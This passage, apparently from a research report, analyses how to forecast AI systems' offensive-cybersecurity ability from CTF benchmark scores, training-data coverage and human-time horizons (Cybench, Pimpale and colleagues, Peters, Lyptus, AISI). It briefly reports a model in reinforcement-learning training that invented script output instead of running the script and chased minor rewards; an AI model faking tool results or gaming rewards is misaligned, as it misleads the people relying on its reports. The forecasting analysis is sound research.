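| None on these attempts | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| 486 real attempts | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| 9,464 simulated attempts | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |

The gains can't come from seeing the test solutions during this extra training. They fit the coverage argument, because a model that has practised on many challenges should do better on new ones from the same classes. But the model also practised using a scaffold, reading long outputs and recovering from mistakes, which would help with any class. One software-engineering model in *Cyber-Zero* solved none of the InterCode-CTF challenges before training and 46.2% afterwards. It probably already knew something about high-school security puzzles, so much of that gain likely came from learning to work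 in the scaffold.

Splitting the results by vulnerability class would help show whether the gain from training came from coverage of specific classes or from general skill. If training helped only on classes in the training data, the gain came from coverage, while an equal gain on classes absent from the data would suggest general skill.

Developers can also provide coverage by generating challenges automatically. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, wrote software that produces puzzles from 50 types of cryptographic weakness and gives each one a new flag, story and set of keys. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. A correct flag earned 1 point, with smaller rewards for code that ran and for answers in the right format.

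The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, only on easy puzzles, because it rarely solved harder ones and learned to collect the smaller rewards instead. They report that its pass@8 on unseen puzzles rose from 35% to 88%. They also report an 80-point gain on the easy puzzles, which must be a different measurement, since 35% plus 80 points would exceed 100%. Both results show that the model became much better at new puzzles of the types it had trained on.

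Some of what the model learned had little to do with cryptography. At first, it often wrote a correct script but made up the output instead of running the script. During training, the share of scripts that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%. Muzsai and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to picoCTF challenges, including some outside cryptography, as one would expect if the model had learned to write and run scripts more reliably as well as learning more attacks.

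### The case for general ability

The opposing view is that gains from reasoning, tool use and reinforcement learning carry over to types of vulnerability with little training data. If so, AI systems may solve challenges involving rare types soon after those involving common ones, and a forecast that treats rare types as a lasting barrier will give dates that are too late.

The timing of recent progress is the strongest argument that it didn't come mainly from growth in published material on each type of vulnerability. Public solutions to standard challenges existed for years before models could solve many of them. Documentation of the main vulnerability types can't have grown enough since 2024 to explain the rise in Cybench scores, although newer models may have trained on solutions to the Cybench tasks themselves.

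According to Macaulay and colleagues, binary exploitation remained difficult for models longer than any other category, even though it is thoroughly documented, because models could not read compiled programs or operate a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Once agents could use tools for these tasks, they improved quickly. At the 2026 DiceCTF qualifier, AI systems solved all but one of the binary exploitation challenges, a difficult attack on the Linux kernel. Macaulay and colleagues also find that moving from a bare model to an agent has raised scores more than moving from one generation of models to the next.

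Tests with and without tools support this. Muzsai and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 of the cryptography puzzles they had generated. Its pass@8 was 32% without tools and 92% when it could run Python, though its token limit was also twice as high with Python. The same change raised GPT-4.1's score only from 26% to 34%. These results suggest that tools help a model more when it can reason about how to use them.

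None of this shows that models succeed on types of vulnerability they have barely seen. The generated puzzles use standard weaknesses, and a debugger may help only by letting a model apply what it has read about memory errors. Macaulay and colleagues say that agents still loop without making progress or invent answers when an attack requires new mathematics, but they base this on experience and do not measure it.

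Some challenges are hard for AI for a reason that neither view addresses: they require physical access or presence, which more training data would not provide. At the Insomni'hack competition, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one involved a file of about eight gigabytes that the organisers handed out physically, one ran on a games console, and one required competitors to trick the organisers in person.

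This evidence suggests that the amount of training data on a type of vulnerability is more useful for predicting which challenges models will solve first than for predicting when they will solve them. Improvements in tools and reasoning seem to explain most of the timing. Forecasts for each type should therefore allow for success on rare types to rise even before many public solutions exist.

### Turning coverage into a forecast

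The simplest forecast divides challenges into two groups. Suppose a model solves 95% of challenges in well-covered classes and 30% of the rest. If 80% of a benchmark's challenges are in well-covered classes, the expected score is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 30% = 76% + 6% = 82%.

At an event where only half of the challenges are in well-covered classes, the same model would score

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 30% = 47.5% + 15% = 62.5%.

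The score drops by 19.5 points although the model has not changed and has memorised nothing. With these success rates, every 10-point change in the mix moves the score by 6.5 points. A forecaster who applies a benchmark score to a live event without adjusting for the mix may mistake the drop for contamination.

The same method works with more groups. A forecaster can set the shares by classifying the challenges from the last two or three years of the event. The best evidence for current success rates is a model's results on challenges newer than its training data. A challenge that needs several techniques belongs in the group for its rarest technique, since an agent that fails at that step won't reach the flag. The following example uses assumed figures.

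| Group of classes | Share of challenges | Success now | Forecast success in a year | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 60% | 95% | 98% | 1.8 |
| Thinly documented | 30% | 45% | 70% | 7.5 |
| New or nearly new | 10% | 15% | 35% | 2.0 |
| Whole event | 100% | 72% | 83.3% | 11.3 |

About two-thirds of the expected gain comes from thinly documented vulnerability classes. Well-documented classes make up most of the event but have little room to improve. The overall success rate would be 78.8% if success on the thinly documented classes reached only 55%, and 87.8% if it reached 85%. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the forecaster expects general ability to carry over to these classes, for which there is the least evidence.

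### When nobody can see the training data

Developers rarely publish their training data, so a forecaster has to guess which classes a model has covered. The overall score doesn't settle the matter. A score of 82% could come from solving 95% of a well-covered 80% and 30% of the rest, as above. It could equally come from solving all of a well-covered 60% and 55% of the rest:

0.60 × 100% + 0.40 × 55% = 60% + 22% = 82%.

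At an event with an even split, the first version predicts 62.5% and the second predicts 77.5%. Two forecasters who agree about the benchmark score can therefore differ by 15 percentage points about the event. They need results for each class to find out who is right, since more runs of the same benchmark won't settle it.

Forecasters can keep the theory that training data coverage improves success testable by labelling how well each class of vulnerability is covered before they see any results. If they instead infer coverage from what a model solves, every success counts as a covered class and every failure as a gap, so no result could refute the theory. To measure coverage, they could count the public solutions published for each class before the training cut-off. They could also ask the model open-ended questions about each class, as Ji and colleagues did, although knowing a technique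 is different from being able to apply it.

Public solutions are also becoming a less reliable guide to how much a model has trained on a class of vulnerability. A developer can generate thousands of private challenges in a class that has hardly any public solutions, as Muzsai and colleagues did on a small scale with 5,000 training puzzles. A forecaster who sees only the public solutions would label the class thinly covered and expect slow progress, but the next model might solve it easily. A new class may also soon become better covered, because competitors publish their solutions after the event and later models can train on them. Forecasters therefore need to date their labels and revise them for each new model.

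Small samples also make it hard to measure success on vulnerability classes with little training data. If a benchmark has 40 challenges and eight are in such classes, a 30% success rate on those eight has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Pooling challenges from several events gives a better estimate, provided that they are all labeled using the same class definitions.

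## Extrapolating benchmark scores

The simplest way to forecast a benchmark score is to plot past scores against time and continue the curve. The method uses only dates and scores, so a forecaster doesn't have to know which vulnerability classes a model has trained on. On Cybench, these forecasts have mostly given dates that were too late.

### Why forecasters use an S-shaped curve

Extrapolating benchmark scores along a straight line soon produces impossible percentages. The best Cybench score rose from 35% at the end of 2024 to 82% at the end of 2025, a gain of 47 points. A line through those two scores gives −12% for the end of 2023 and 129% for the end of 2026.

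Forecasters therefore usually fit a logistic curve, which starts near 0%, climbs fastest at 50% and levels off just below 100%:

s(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here s is the score as a fraction, t is the date in years, t₀ is the date when the score passes 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. The arithmetic is easier in log-odds. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share unsolved, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the curve into a straight line with slope k:

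ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = k(t − t₀).

On the log-odds scale, 50% is 0, 90% is 2.20, 95% is 2.94 and 99% is 4.60. If a score rises at a constant rate on this scale, going from 95% to 99% takes as long as going from 50% to 84%.

An S-shaped curve is reasonable if tasks differ in difficulty and models improve steadily. Models can solve few tasks at first, then most of them, until only a few hard ones remain. But many curves have this shape, and a logistic curve implies a long tail of ever harder tasks. Cybench's first solve times are instead spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and stop at about 25 hours, so models may solve the last tasks sooner than a logistic curve predicts.

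For benchmarks with a maximum score, including Cybench, TakeOverBench fits logistic curves to record scores and starts each projection from the latest record. A lucky record therefore shifts the whole projection. AI 2027 also uses a logistic curve for Cybench.

### A forecast from two scores

Two scores are enough to draw a logistic curve. The log-odds are

ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = −0.62 at the end of 2024, and  
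ln(0.82 ÷ 0.18) = 1.52 at the end of 2025.

The slope is the difference, about 2.14 log-odds a year. Reaching 90% requires a rise of 0.68 log-odds, which would take 0.68 ÷ 2.14 = 0.32 years, until late April 2026. Reaching 95% requires a rise of 1.43 from the same starting point, which would take until around the end of August.

Anthropic's own tests showed faster progress than the curve predicted. Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when the curve predicted about 85%, and 100% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, nearly five months before the curve reached 95%. Despite its faults, the straight line came closer to the February score, since it passes 90% in early March.

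However, Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks in February and 35 in April. If every omitted task counts as a failure, the scores fall to 86% and 87.5%. Meta's 92.9%, published by August, is then the first known score above 90% on all 40 tasks, and the curve's April date may have been too early. The models are unlikely to have failed every omitted task, but a forecaster testing the curve has to choose how to score those tasks.

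Cybench has so few tasks that one more or one fewer can move the forecast by weeks. Each is worth 2.5 points.

| End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Slope per year | 90% in 2026 | 95% in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 82% | 2.14 | Late April | End of August |
| 35% | 79.5% (one task fewer) | 1.97 | Early June | Late October |
| 35% | 84.5% (one task more) | 2.31 | Around 20 March | Mid-July |
| 32.5% (one task fewer) | 82% | 2.25 | Around 20 April | Around 20 August |
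| 37.5% (one task more) | 82% | 2.03 | Early May | Mid-September |

An error in the later score shifts the forecast more than an error in the earlier one because it changes both the slope and the projection's starting point. Changing the later score by one task in either direction gives a range of 11 weeks for the 90% date, compared with less than two weeks for the earlier score. The later score, 82%, comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November. Using that release date instead of the end of the year makes the 90% forecast earlier, in early March.

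Any two-parameter curve also fits two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. Even with the right curve, the forecast could be off by a few months, because the best score changes only when someone tests a new model.

### The study by Pimpale and colleagues

Pimpale and colleagues published a more thorough forecast in February 2025. They aimed to predict the frontier, or the best agent's score at any given time, whereas earlier work had often predicted the average performance of future models. Besides Cybench, they covered SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a score of 1.0 represents expert performance.

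They compared six methods. Each starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used in its initial training. From there, it can predict the benchmark score directly with a logistic curve, or in two steps, with a general measure of ability in between. The researchers tried two such measures:

- PC-1, the first principal component of a table of models and their scores on several benchmarks. It is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, around 80% in earlier research.
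- The rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons.

The researchers backtested all six methods by fitting them to older results and checking their predictions against newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They chose the method that predicts Arena rating from release date, then benchmark score from Arena rating. They chose it partly because it was competitive in the backtests and partly because release dates and Arena ratings are public, while developers of leading models often keep their training computation secret. The backtests support the Cybench forecast only indirectly, since the leaderboard's benchmarks test answers to questions rather than the work of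 agents.

The chosen method fits two equations:

E = a + b × t  
ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = c × (E − E₀).

In the first equation, the best Arena rating, E, rises by b points a year. In the second, a benchmark's log-odds rise by c for each rating point, and E₀ is the rating at which a model scores 50%. Substituting the first into the second makes the log-odds rise linearly over time with slope b × c, so the final curve has the same form as the one from two scores. This method can draw on more data, because the first equation can use models that nobody has run on Cybench and the second can use models that were never the best.

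#### Low and high elicitation

For the low-elicitation forecasts, the researchers ran 17 models in a simple scaffold that they made little effort to improve. For the high-elicitation forecasts, they used the best publicly reported scores, which came from better scaffolds, tools and prompts. RE-Bench had no public results of that kind.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
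|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The final column shows the scores that Epoch AI gives for the AI Digest survey. On Cybench, the high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low and the low-elicitation forecast was 27 points too low. The low-elicitation forecast described agents in a basic scaffold, though, so comparing it with the best score from any developer is a harsh test. The RE-Bench comparison is even rougher, because Binksmith and colleagues took that benchmark's best score for the end of 2024, 0.61, from the best of 128 short runs, which is far from minimal elicitation.

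Pimpale and colleagues expected scores on Cybench to reach 90% in June 2027 with low elicitation and in December 2026 with high elicitation (95% interval of April 2026 to April 2029). They calculated such intervals by bootstrapping the models, refitting the curve to 10,000 resamples and recording the date from each.

Anthropic's 93% score in February 2026 came ten months before the forecast's central date of December and two months before its interval began in April. If the three tasks Anthropic didn't run count as failures, scores reached 90% later, possibly within the interval, but still months before December.

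### Why the forecast was too low

The study's forecast seems to have started too low and risen too slowly. Its high-elicitation forecasts of 66% for January 2026 and 90% for December 2026 imply a slope of about 1.7 log-odds a year. Extending that line back to January 2025 gives a score of about 27%, but Epoch AI's figure for the best score was 35%. In log-odds, the low starting level accounts for a little under half of the error at the end of 2025. The rest comes from the slope, which was 1.7 instead of 2.1.

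#### Reasoning models

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their data came almost entirely from models that had improved through larger initial training. According to *AI in 2025*, extensive further training in reasoning appeared only in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview. Models trained this way make better use of extra computation while working on a task. Only one of the study's high-elicitation scaffolds used an o1 model, so some of the researchers thought the forecasts were too conservative.

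Scores from the official Cybench leaderboard, which TakeOverBench copies, can serve as a check. The record was 10% in March 2024, 23% in January 2025 and 55% in September 2025, dating each score by the model's release. The log-odds of the record score rose by about 1.1 a year before January 2025 and about 2.1 a year afterwards. Since 10% is only four tasks, one task more or less could put the earlier rate anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4, still well below 2.1. Continuing the earlier trend from January 2025 would have given a forecast of about 45% for the end of the year.

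The timing only partly supports this explanation. On the same leaderboard, o1-preview scored 10%, less than GPT-4o, which came out four months earlier and wasn't trained to reason in this way. The faster progress came in 2025, when developers were also training models to work as agents. Reasoning alone may therefore matter less than reasoning combined with practice at using tools.

The SWE-bench Verified results also pose a problem for this explanation. Better reasoning should have raised scores there too, but they came in six points below the high-elicitation forecast. Faulty tasks may have lowered scores and hidden some of the improvement.

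#### Weak elicitation

The low and high forecasts differed by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because few people had tried hard to raise scores there. If so, 2024 models could already do more than their published scores indicated, and a curve fitted to those scores would start too low.

The errors across the three benchmarks fit this account. The forecast was slightly too high on the benchmark where developers had worked hardest on elicitation, and too low on the two where they had done little. But three benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern, and the RE-Bench comparison mixes different set-ups. Weak elicitation also can't explain all of the Cybench error, because Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 fairly ordinary software: a code editor, a terminal and standard security tools.

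#### Few frontier models

Only a few models are ever the best in the world, so the study had little data on the frontier. This explains why the interval for reaching 90% was three years wide, but it doesn't explain well why the result came at or before the interval's early end. Bootstrapping shows how much the forecast depends on which models were in the sample, but it resamples the same models and fits the same kind of curve each time. The interval therefore doesn't account for changes in how developers train models.

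Another possible cause is the use of Arena ratings. These are based on which chat answers people prefer, which has little to do with exploiting a weakness in a program. If developers train a model to work as an agent, its Cybench score may jump while its rating barely moves. Comparing the actual Arena ratings of late 2025 with the predicted ones would help locate the error. If they are close, the error lay in predicting benchmark scores from ratings.

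### When the method fails

**A ceiling below 100%.** If broken tasks leave only a share L of the benchmark solvable, the curve becomes

s(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

and the quantity to plot is ln(s ÷ (L − s)). Suppose two of Cybench's 40 tasks were broken, so that L is 0.95. The same scores of 35% and 82% then give 90% in about the second week of June 2026, more than six weeks later than before, and the curve never reaches 95%. Cybench's true ceiling must be higher than that, because Meta's model scored 97.0% with ten attempts.

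The ceiling is more of a concern on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI cites error rates of 5% to 10%, and the models it ran had together solved 87% of the problems. Some participants in the AI Digest survey reasoned that scores were on the steep part of the S-curve and would soon approach 90%, but scores reached 80.9%. A forecaster needs to know the ceiling to identify the steep part of the curve, and it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early scores.

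**Changes in training methods.** A logistic curve assumes that log-odds keep rising at the same rate, but on the leaderboard that rate roughly doubled within two years. Progress on other measures of cyber ability has sped up too. In February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber task that models can handle was about half the estimate it had published three months earlier. AISI warns that its fitted trend is "not a future prediction".

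Starting the line from the official leaderboard's 18% for the end of 2024, instead of Epoch AI's 35%, gives a slope of 3.0 and moves the 90% date from late April to late March. But that slope would reflect both real improvement in the models and differences in who tested them and how.

Scores from a single tester can also mislead over a short period. Anthropic used its own set-up to test three models released within five months, and their scores of 60%, 79% and 93% imply a slope of about 6 log-odds a year. Part of that may be real acceleration, but a few months are too short to distinguish a trend from a cluster of good releases. If the grading fault that Anthropic later corrected had lowered the 82% score by about five points, the original two-point forecast would have put 90% in mid-February. The agreement with Opus 4.6's release is less impressive than it looks, because the corrected grading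 also raises that model's score to 100%.

**Saturation.** A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so it can't be plotted. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure. Mythos Preview's result then has log-odds of 4.3 if counted as 35 tasks out of 35, or 6.6 if all 350 attempts are counted. The choice between counting tasks and counting attempts therefore shifts the result by more than a year of progress at the 2025 pace.

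The curve also gives no information about performance on challenges harder than those in the benchmark. After the grading correction, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, but Mythos Preview did much better on a test based on the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave the models crashes found in an older version of Firefox and asked them to turn one into a working attack that could copy a secret file. Opus 4.6 exploited only one bug, and not reliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four. Anthropic had also noted in February that Opus 4.6 failed many of the hardest tasks in its wider testing.

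A forecaster can start again with a harder test, but it will have a shorter history of scores. In September 2026, Anthropic summarised the hacking ability of its newest models with tests such as ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test. Few models have been evaluated on these tests, so there is little data for fitting a trend. The forecaster can't reuse the slope from Cybench, because log-odds on one set of tasks don't translate into log-odds on another.

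### Adding computation and combining benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues left out the computation that an agent uses during an attempt, which can substantially affect its performance. AISI's later *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One required a 32-step attack on a company and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computation budget was multiplied by a given factor, and AISI saw no plateau.

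A forecaster could add the token budget, B, to the logistic model:

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a + b × t + c × log₂(B) + d × t × log₂(B).

The term with c measures how much a doubling of the budget adds at the starting date. The term with d allows newer models to gain more from each doubling, as AISI found they did in its work on test budgets. If d is above zero, progress looks faster at larger budgets, so a slope for "AI systems" is only clear if the budget is stated. Fitting four parameters takes many more results than fitting two, ideally from several models each tested at several budgets. AISI's results measure progress through a long attack, so they support including the budget but don't provide parameter values for Cybench.

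Forecasters can get around saturation by combining many benchmarks into an index. The index places models on one scale using all their test results, and its maintainers can add harder tests as models saturate the old ones. PC-1 was an early version of this idea, and Anthropic now tracks its models on an adapted version of Epoch AI's index. A forecaster could use such an index instead of the Arena rating, since benchmarks are closer to CTF challenges than votes on chat answers are.

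The rate at which an index rises can still change. Anthropic found that its own index began rising faster at Mythos Preview, although the size of the change varied a good deal with the choice of data and method. It traced the gain to particular advances by human researchers. If those advances were a one-time gain, later models should return to the old rate of improvement from a higher level, but if similar advances keep coming, the faster rate should continue. A forecaster would need results from several later models to tell which had happened.

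## Predicting from the time challenges take people

Forecasters can measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon puts a two-minute puzzle and a two-day one on the same scale. Unlike a percentage score, it has no upper limit, so it can keep rising after models saturate a benchmark such as Cybench, as long as testers add longer tasks. Its weakness is that it depends on human completion times, which CTF competitions rarely record in a usable form.

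### From human times to a date

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, developed the method for software tasks. It has four steps:

1. Give each task a human time, by timing people or by estimating.
2. Run each model on the tasks and record its successes and failures.
3. For each model, fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time, and read off the time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.
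4. Plot these horizons against the models' release dates and fit an exponential trend.

The curve in step 3 is logistic, like the one for benchmark scores, but with human time in place of the date. If a task takes people a time t and the model's 50% horizon is h, the model's chance of success, p, is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t))).

When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. The slope b sets how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, traces the curve to item response theory, which exam designers use to put students' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. METR added the idea of measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people.

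The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success means log-odds of 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39 ÷ b doublings shorter. If b is 0.6, it has to be 2.3 doublings shorter, or about a fifth as long. A model that completes half of three-hour tasks would then complete 80% of 36-minute tasks. In *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of the same kind, models from 2025 had 50% horizons of about 1 to 2.5 hours, but even the newest mostly had 80% horizons under an hour.

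For step 4, let H₀ be the horizon now and D the doubling time in months. After m months the horizon is

H = H₀ × 2^(m ÷ D), which rearranges to m = D × log₂(H ÷ H₀).

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of three hours and horizons double every six months. A horizon of 24 hours is eight times as long, or three doublings, so the best model is forecast to reach it in 18 months. The best model at that date would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. With b at 0.6, reaching 80% on them would take another 2.3 doublings, or 14 months.

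The doubling time depends heavily on which models are included in the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025. An earlier version of the analysis, which used models from 2023 onwards and left out very short tasks, gave 172 days. Using only models from 2024 gave about three months. Kwa and colleagues judged that a forecast from so little data would not be robust, and added tasks that take people less than two seconds to measure models as old as GPT-2. A longer record gives a steadier trend, but much of it covers models that were built differently from today's.

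### Peters: a six-minute horizon in mid-2025

Sean Peters, a software engineer, ran a self-funded hobby project that applied METR's method to hacking. He combined five datasets so that the tasks would range from single commands to day-long challenges.

| Dataset | Tasks | Human time | Where the times came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench, very short terminal tasks | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Estimates, anchored to some he timed himself |
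| NL2Bash, turning English into commands | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates with AI help |
| NYU CTF Bench, a selection | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | First solve times |

Each model made one attempt at each task, with at most 15 tool calls on InterCode-CTF and 25 on the two harder CTF sets. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% chance of solving tasks that take people six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months since 2019. The horizon METR measured for software tasks was about an hour at the time, ten times as long.

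The trend fits its data closely, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit), but Peters had only seven leading models. None were released between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because companies had withdrawn the older ones. He gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on every CTF challenge without running them. Extending the trend back from six minutes in June 2025 to GPT-2's release in November 2019 takes more than 13 halvings and gives about 0.03 seconds. His shortest task takes a person half a second, so he could not test the early end of the trend.

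Among recent models, OpenAI's small o4-mini came out slightly ahead of its larger o3 and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader suggested the lead was real, because small models are cheaper to train by reinforcement learning and often do well on technical tests. Peters thought noise was the most likely explanation, because each model had only one attempt and few tasks took longer than about ten minutes. METR runs each model around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

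Peters wrote that at this rate the horizon could reach a full week in "a little over five years". His own figures give a shorter time. A calendar week is 10,080 minutes, or 1,680 times six minutes, and

5 × log₂(1,680) = 5 × 10.7 ≈ 54 months,

which is about four and a half years, or late 2029. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even a doubling time of 5.5 months would give slightly less than five years. If "a week" means 40 hours of work, which is the more natural reading for a measure of human labour, the answer is 43 months, or early 2029. All of these dates assume that the trend continues for eight to eleven more doublings.

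### Lyptus Research: ten professionals and a three-hour horizon

Peters's project led him to found Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which repeated the study with better data on how long people take. In his report to funders on Manifund, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters puts the cost at about $70,000, including roughly $10,000 to pay the experts and another $10,000 to run the models.

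The new study, published in 2026, used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped to calibrate (Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*). The benchmarks are Peters's original five plus CyberGym and CVEBench, which also uses vulnerabilities in real software. Horizons doubled every 9.8 months across leading models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two newest leading models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. GLM-5, which anyone can download, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. A forecaster whose question allows only downloadable models could add about half a year to the date, although that estimate rests on one model.

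Peters finds a doubling time of five months since 2019, while Lyptus finds 9.8 months over the same years. Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months is closer to Peters's but covers a different period. The two studies differ most on the oldest model, GPT-2. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives GPT-2's horizon in the Lyptus study as 30 seconds, roughly a thousand times the value that Peters's trend implies. Since the model is the same in both studies, the gap must come from the tasks, their human times and the way each trend was fitted.

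For its main results, Lyptus limited models to two million tokens per task. The Decoder reports that raising the limit to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The higher limit alone produced 1.8 doublings, equal to about ten months of progress at the recent pace the study estimated.

The 10.5-hour figure needs some caution. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, describes the test as a rerun of the tasks the model had failed. If so, some of the gain would have come from a second attempt rather than from the extra tokens. The summary also gives 6.8 hours as the longest human time in the study, so a 10.5-hour horizon would lie beyond every task the model attempted, and its exact value would depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

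Projections from this one study can differ by almost two years. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours if projected from February 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 hours (two million tokens) | 9.8 months | June 2028 |
| 3.2 hours (two million tokens) | 5.7 months | June 2027 |
| 10.5 hours (ten million tokens) | 5.7 months | End of August 2026 |

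The earliest date has already passed. Checking whether the forecast came true would require a set of challenges that take experts about a day, with reliable human solve times for each.

### AISI: 80% reliability and a fixed token budget

Of the three, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best data on how long tasks take people. In its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts had made timed attempts at more than a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. The tasks are self-contained puzzles in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task and reports the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

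In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one release produced the faster trend. This check doesn't cover errors in the human times or the effect of the token cap. AISI later found a trend about 60% steeper with a larger budget of 50 million tokens, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three.

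METR's results for software give some support to AISI's estimate. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The two organisations use different tasks and different people to time them, so their agreement on the pace is better evidence than either estimate alone. Some agreement is to be expected, though, because both tested many of the same companies' models, and the improvements that help with programming also help with hacking.

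Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. By a rough calculation from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, the eight-month trend gives an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes six months later, and the 4.7-month trend gives about 39 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

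AISI does not know whether these two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks can't show which. A horizon is the task length at which a model starts to fail, so when a model rarely fails on the longest tasks, there is almost no data on failures to fit the curve to. This is why the upper error bars for both models are very large. AISI also has only six tasks in the eight-hour range and few human timings for them. Measuring in human time therefore only delays the ceiling effect seen in Cybench until models can solve the longest tasks in the set.

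Plotting horizons against release dates can also hide progress within a single model. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version of the model, which completed the simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

### Why six minutes and three hours do not belong on one graph

A forecaster who wants a longer record might join the Peters and Lyptus results, since the same researcher produced both. Together they would show a 32-fold increase, from six minutes in June 2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026. That is five doublings in eight months, or one every seven weeks.

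Neither study supports a pace of five doublings in eight months. On Peters's trend, the horizon would grow from six minutes to 18 in that time. Lyptus's recent trend implies a horizon of about 73 minutes in mid-2025, eight months before it reached 3.2 hours. On either trend, real progress accounts for about 1.5 of the five doublings. The other 3.5, a factor of about 11, come from differences in how the studies measured the horizon.

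| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times | Mostly AI-assisted estimates; first solve times for Cybench | Estimates calibrated with ten professionals | Experts timed on over a third of tasks; estimates for the rest |
| Budget per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF challenges | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Horizon | 6 minutes, June 2025 | 3.2 hours, February 2026 | 16 minutes, September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
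| Doubling time | 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

Differences in human times could explain most of the gap. Peters estimated that InterCode-CTF tasks take between ten seconds and ten minutes. According to the unsigned summary, Lyptus's range for the same benchmark is 4.5 to 41 minutes, 27 times as long at the low end and about four times as long at the high end. The two studies may have used different tasks from the benchmark, so the ends of the ranges need not match. Still, if a model solves the same tasks in both studies, its estimated horizon will be longer in the study with longer human times.

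Budgets probably explain much of the remaining gap. A tight limit, such as Peters's 25 tool calls, cuts off the longest challenges first, which AISI warns lowers the measured horizon. Tool calls don't convert exactly into tokens, but Lyptus's fivefold increase in tokens raised the horizon by 1.8 doublings, about half of the unexplained gap. Peters's single attempt per task made his results noisier but did not bias them.

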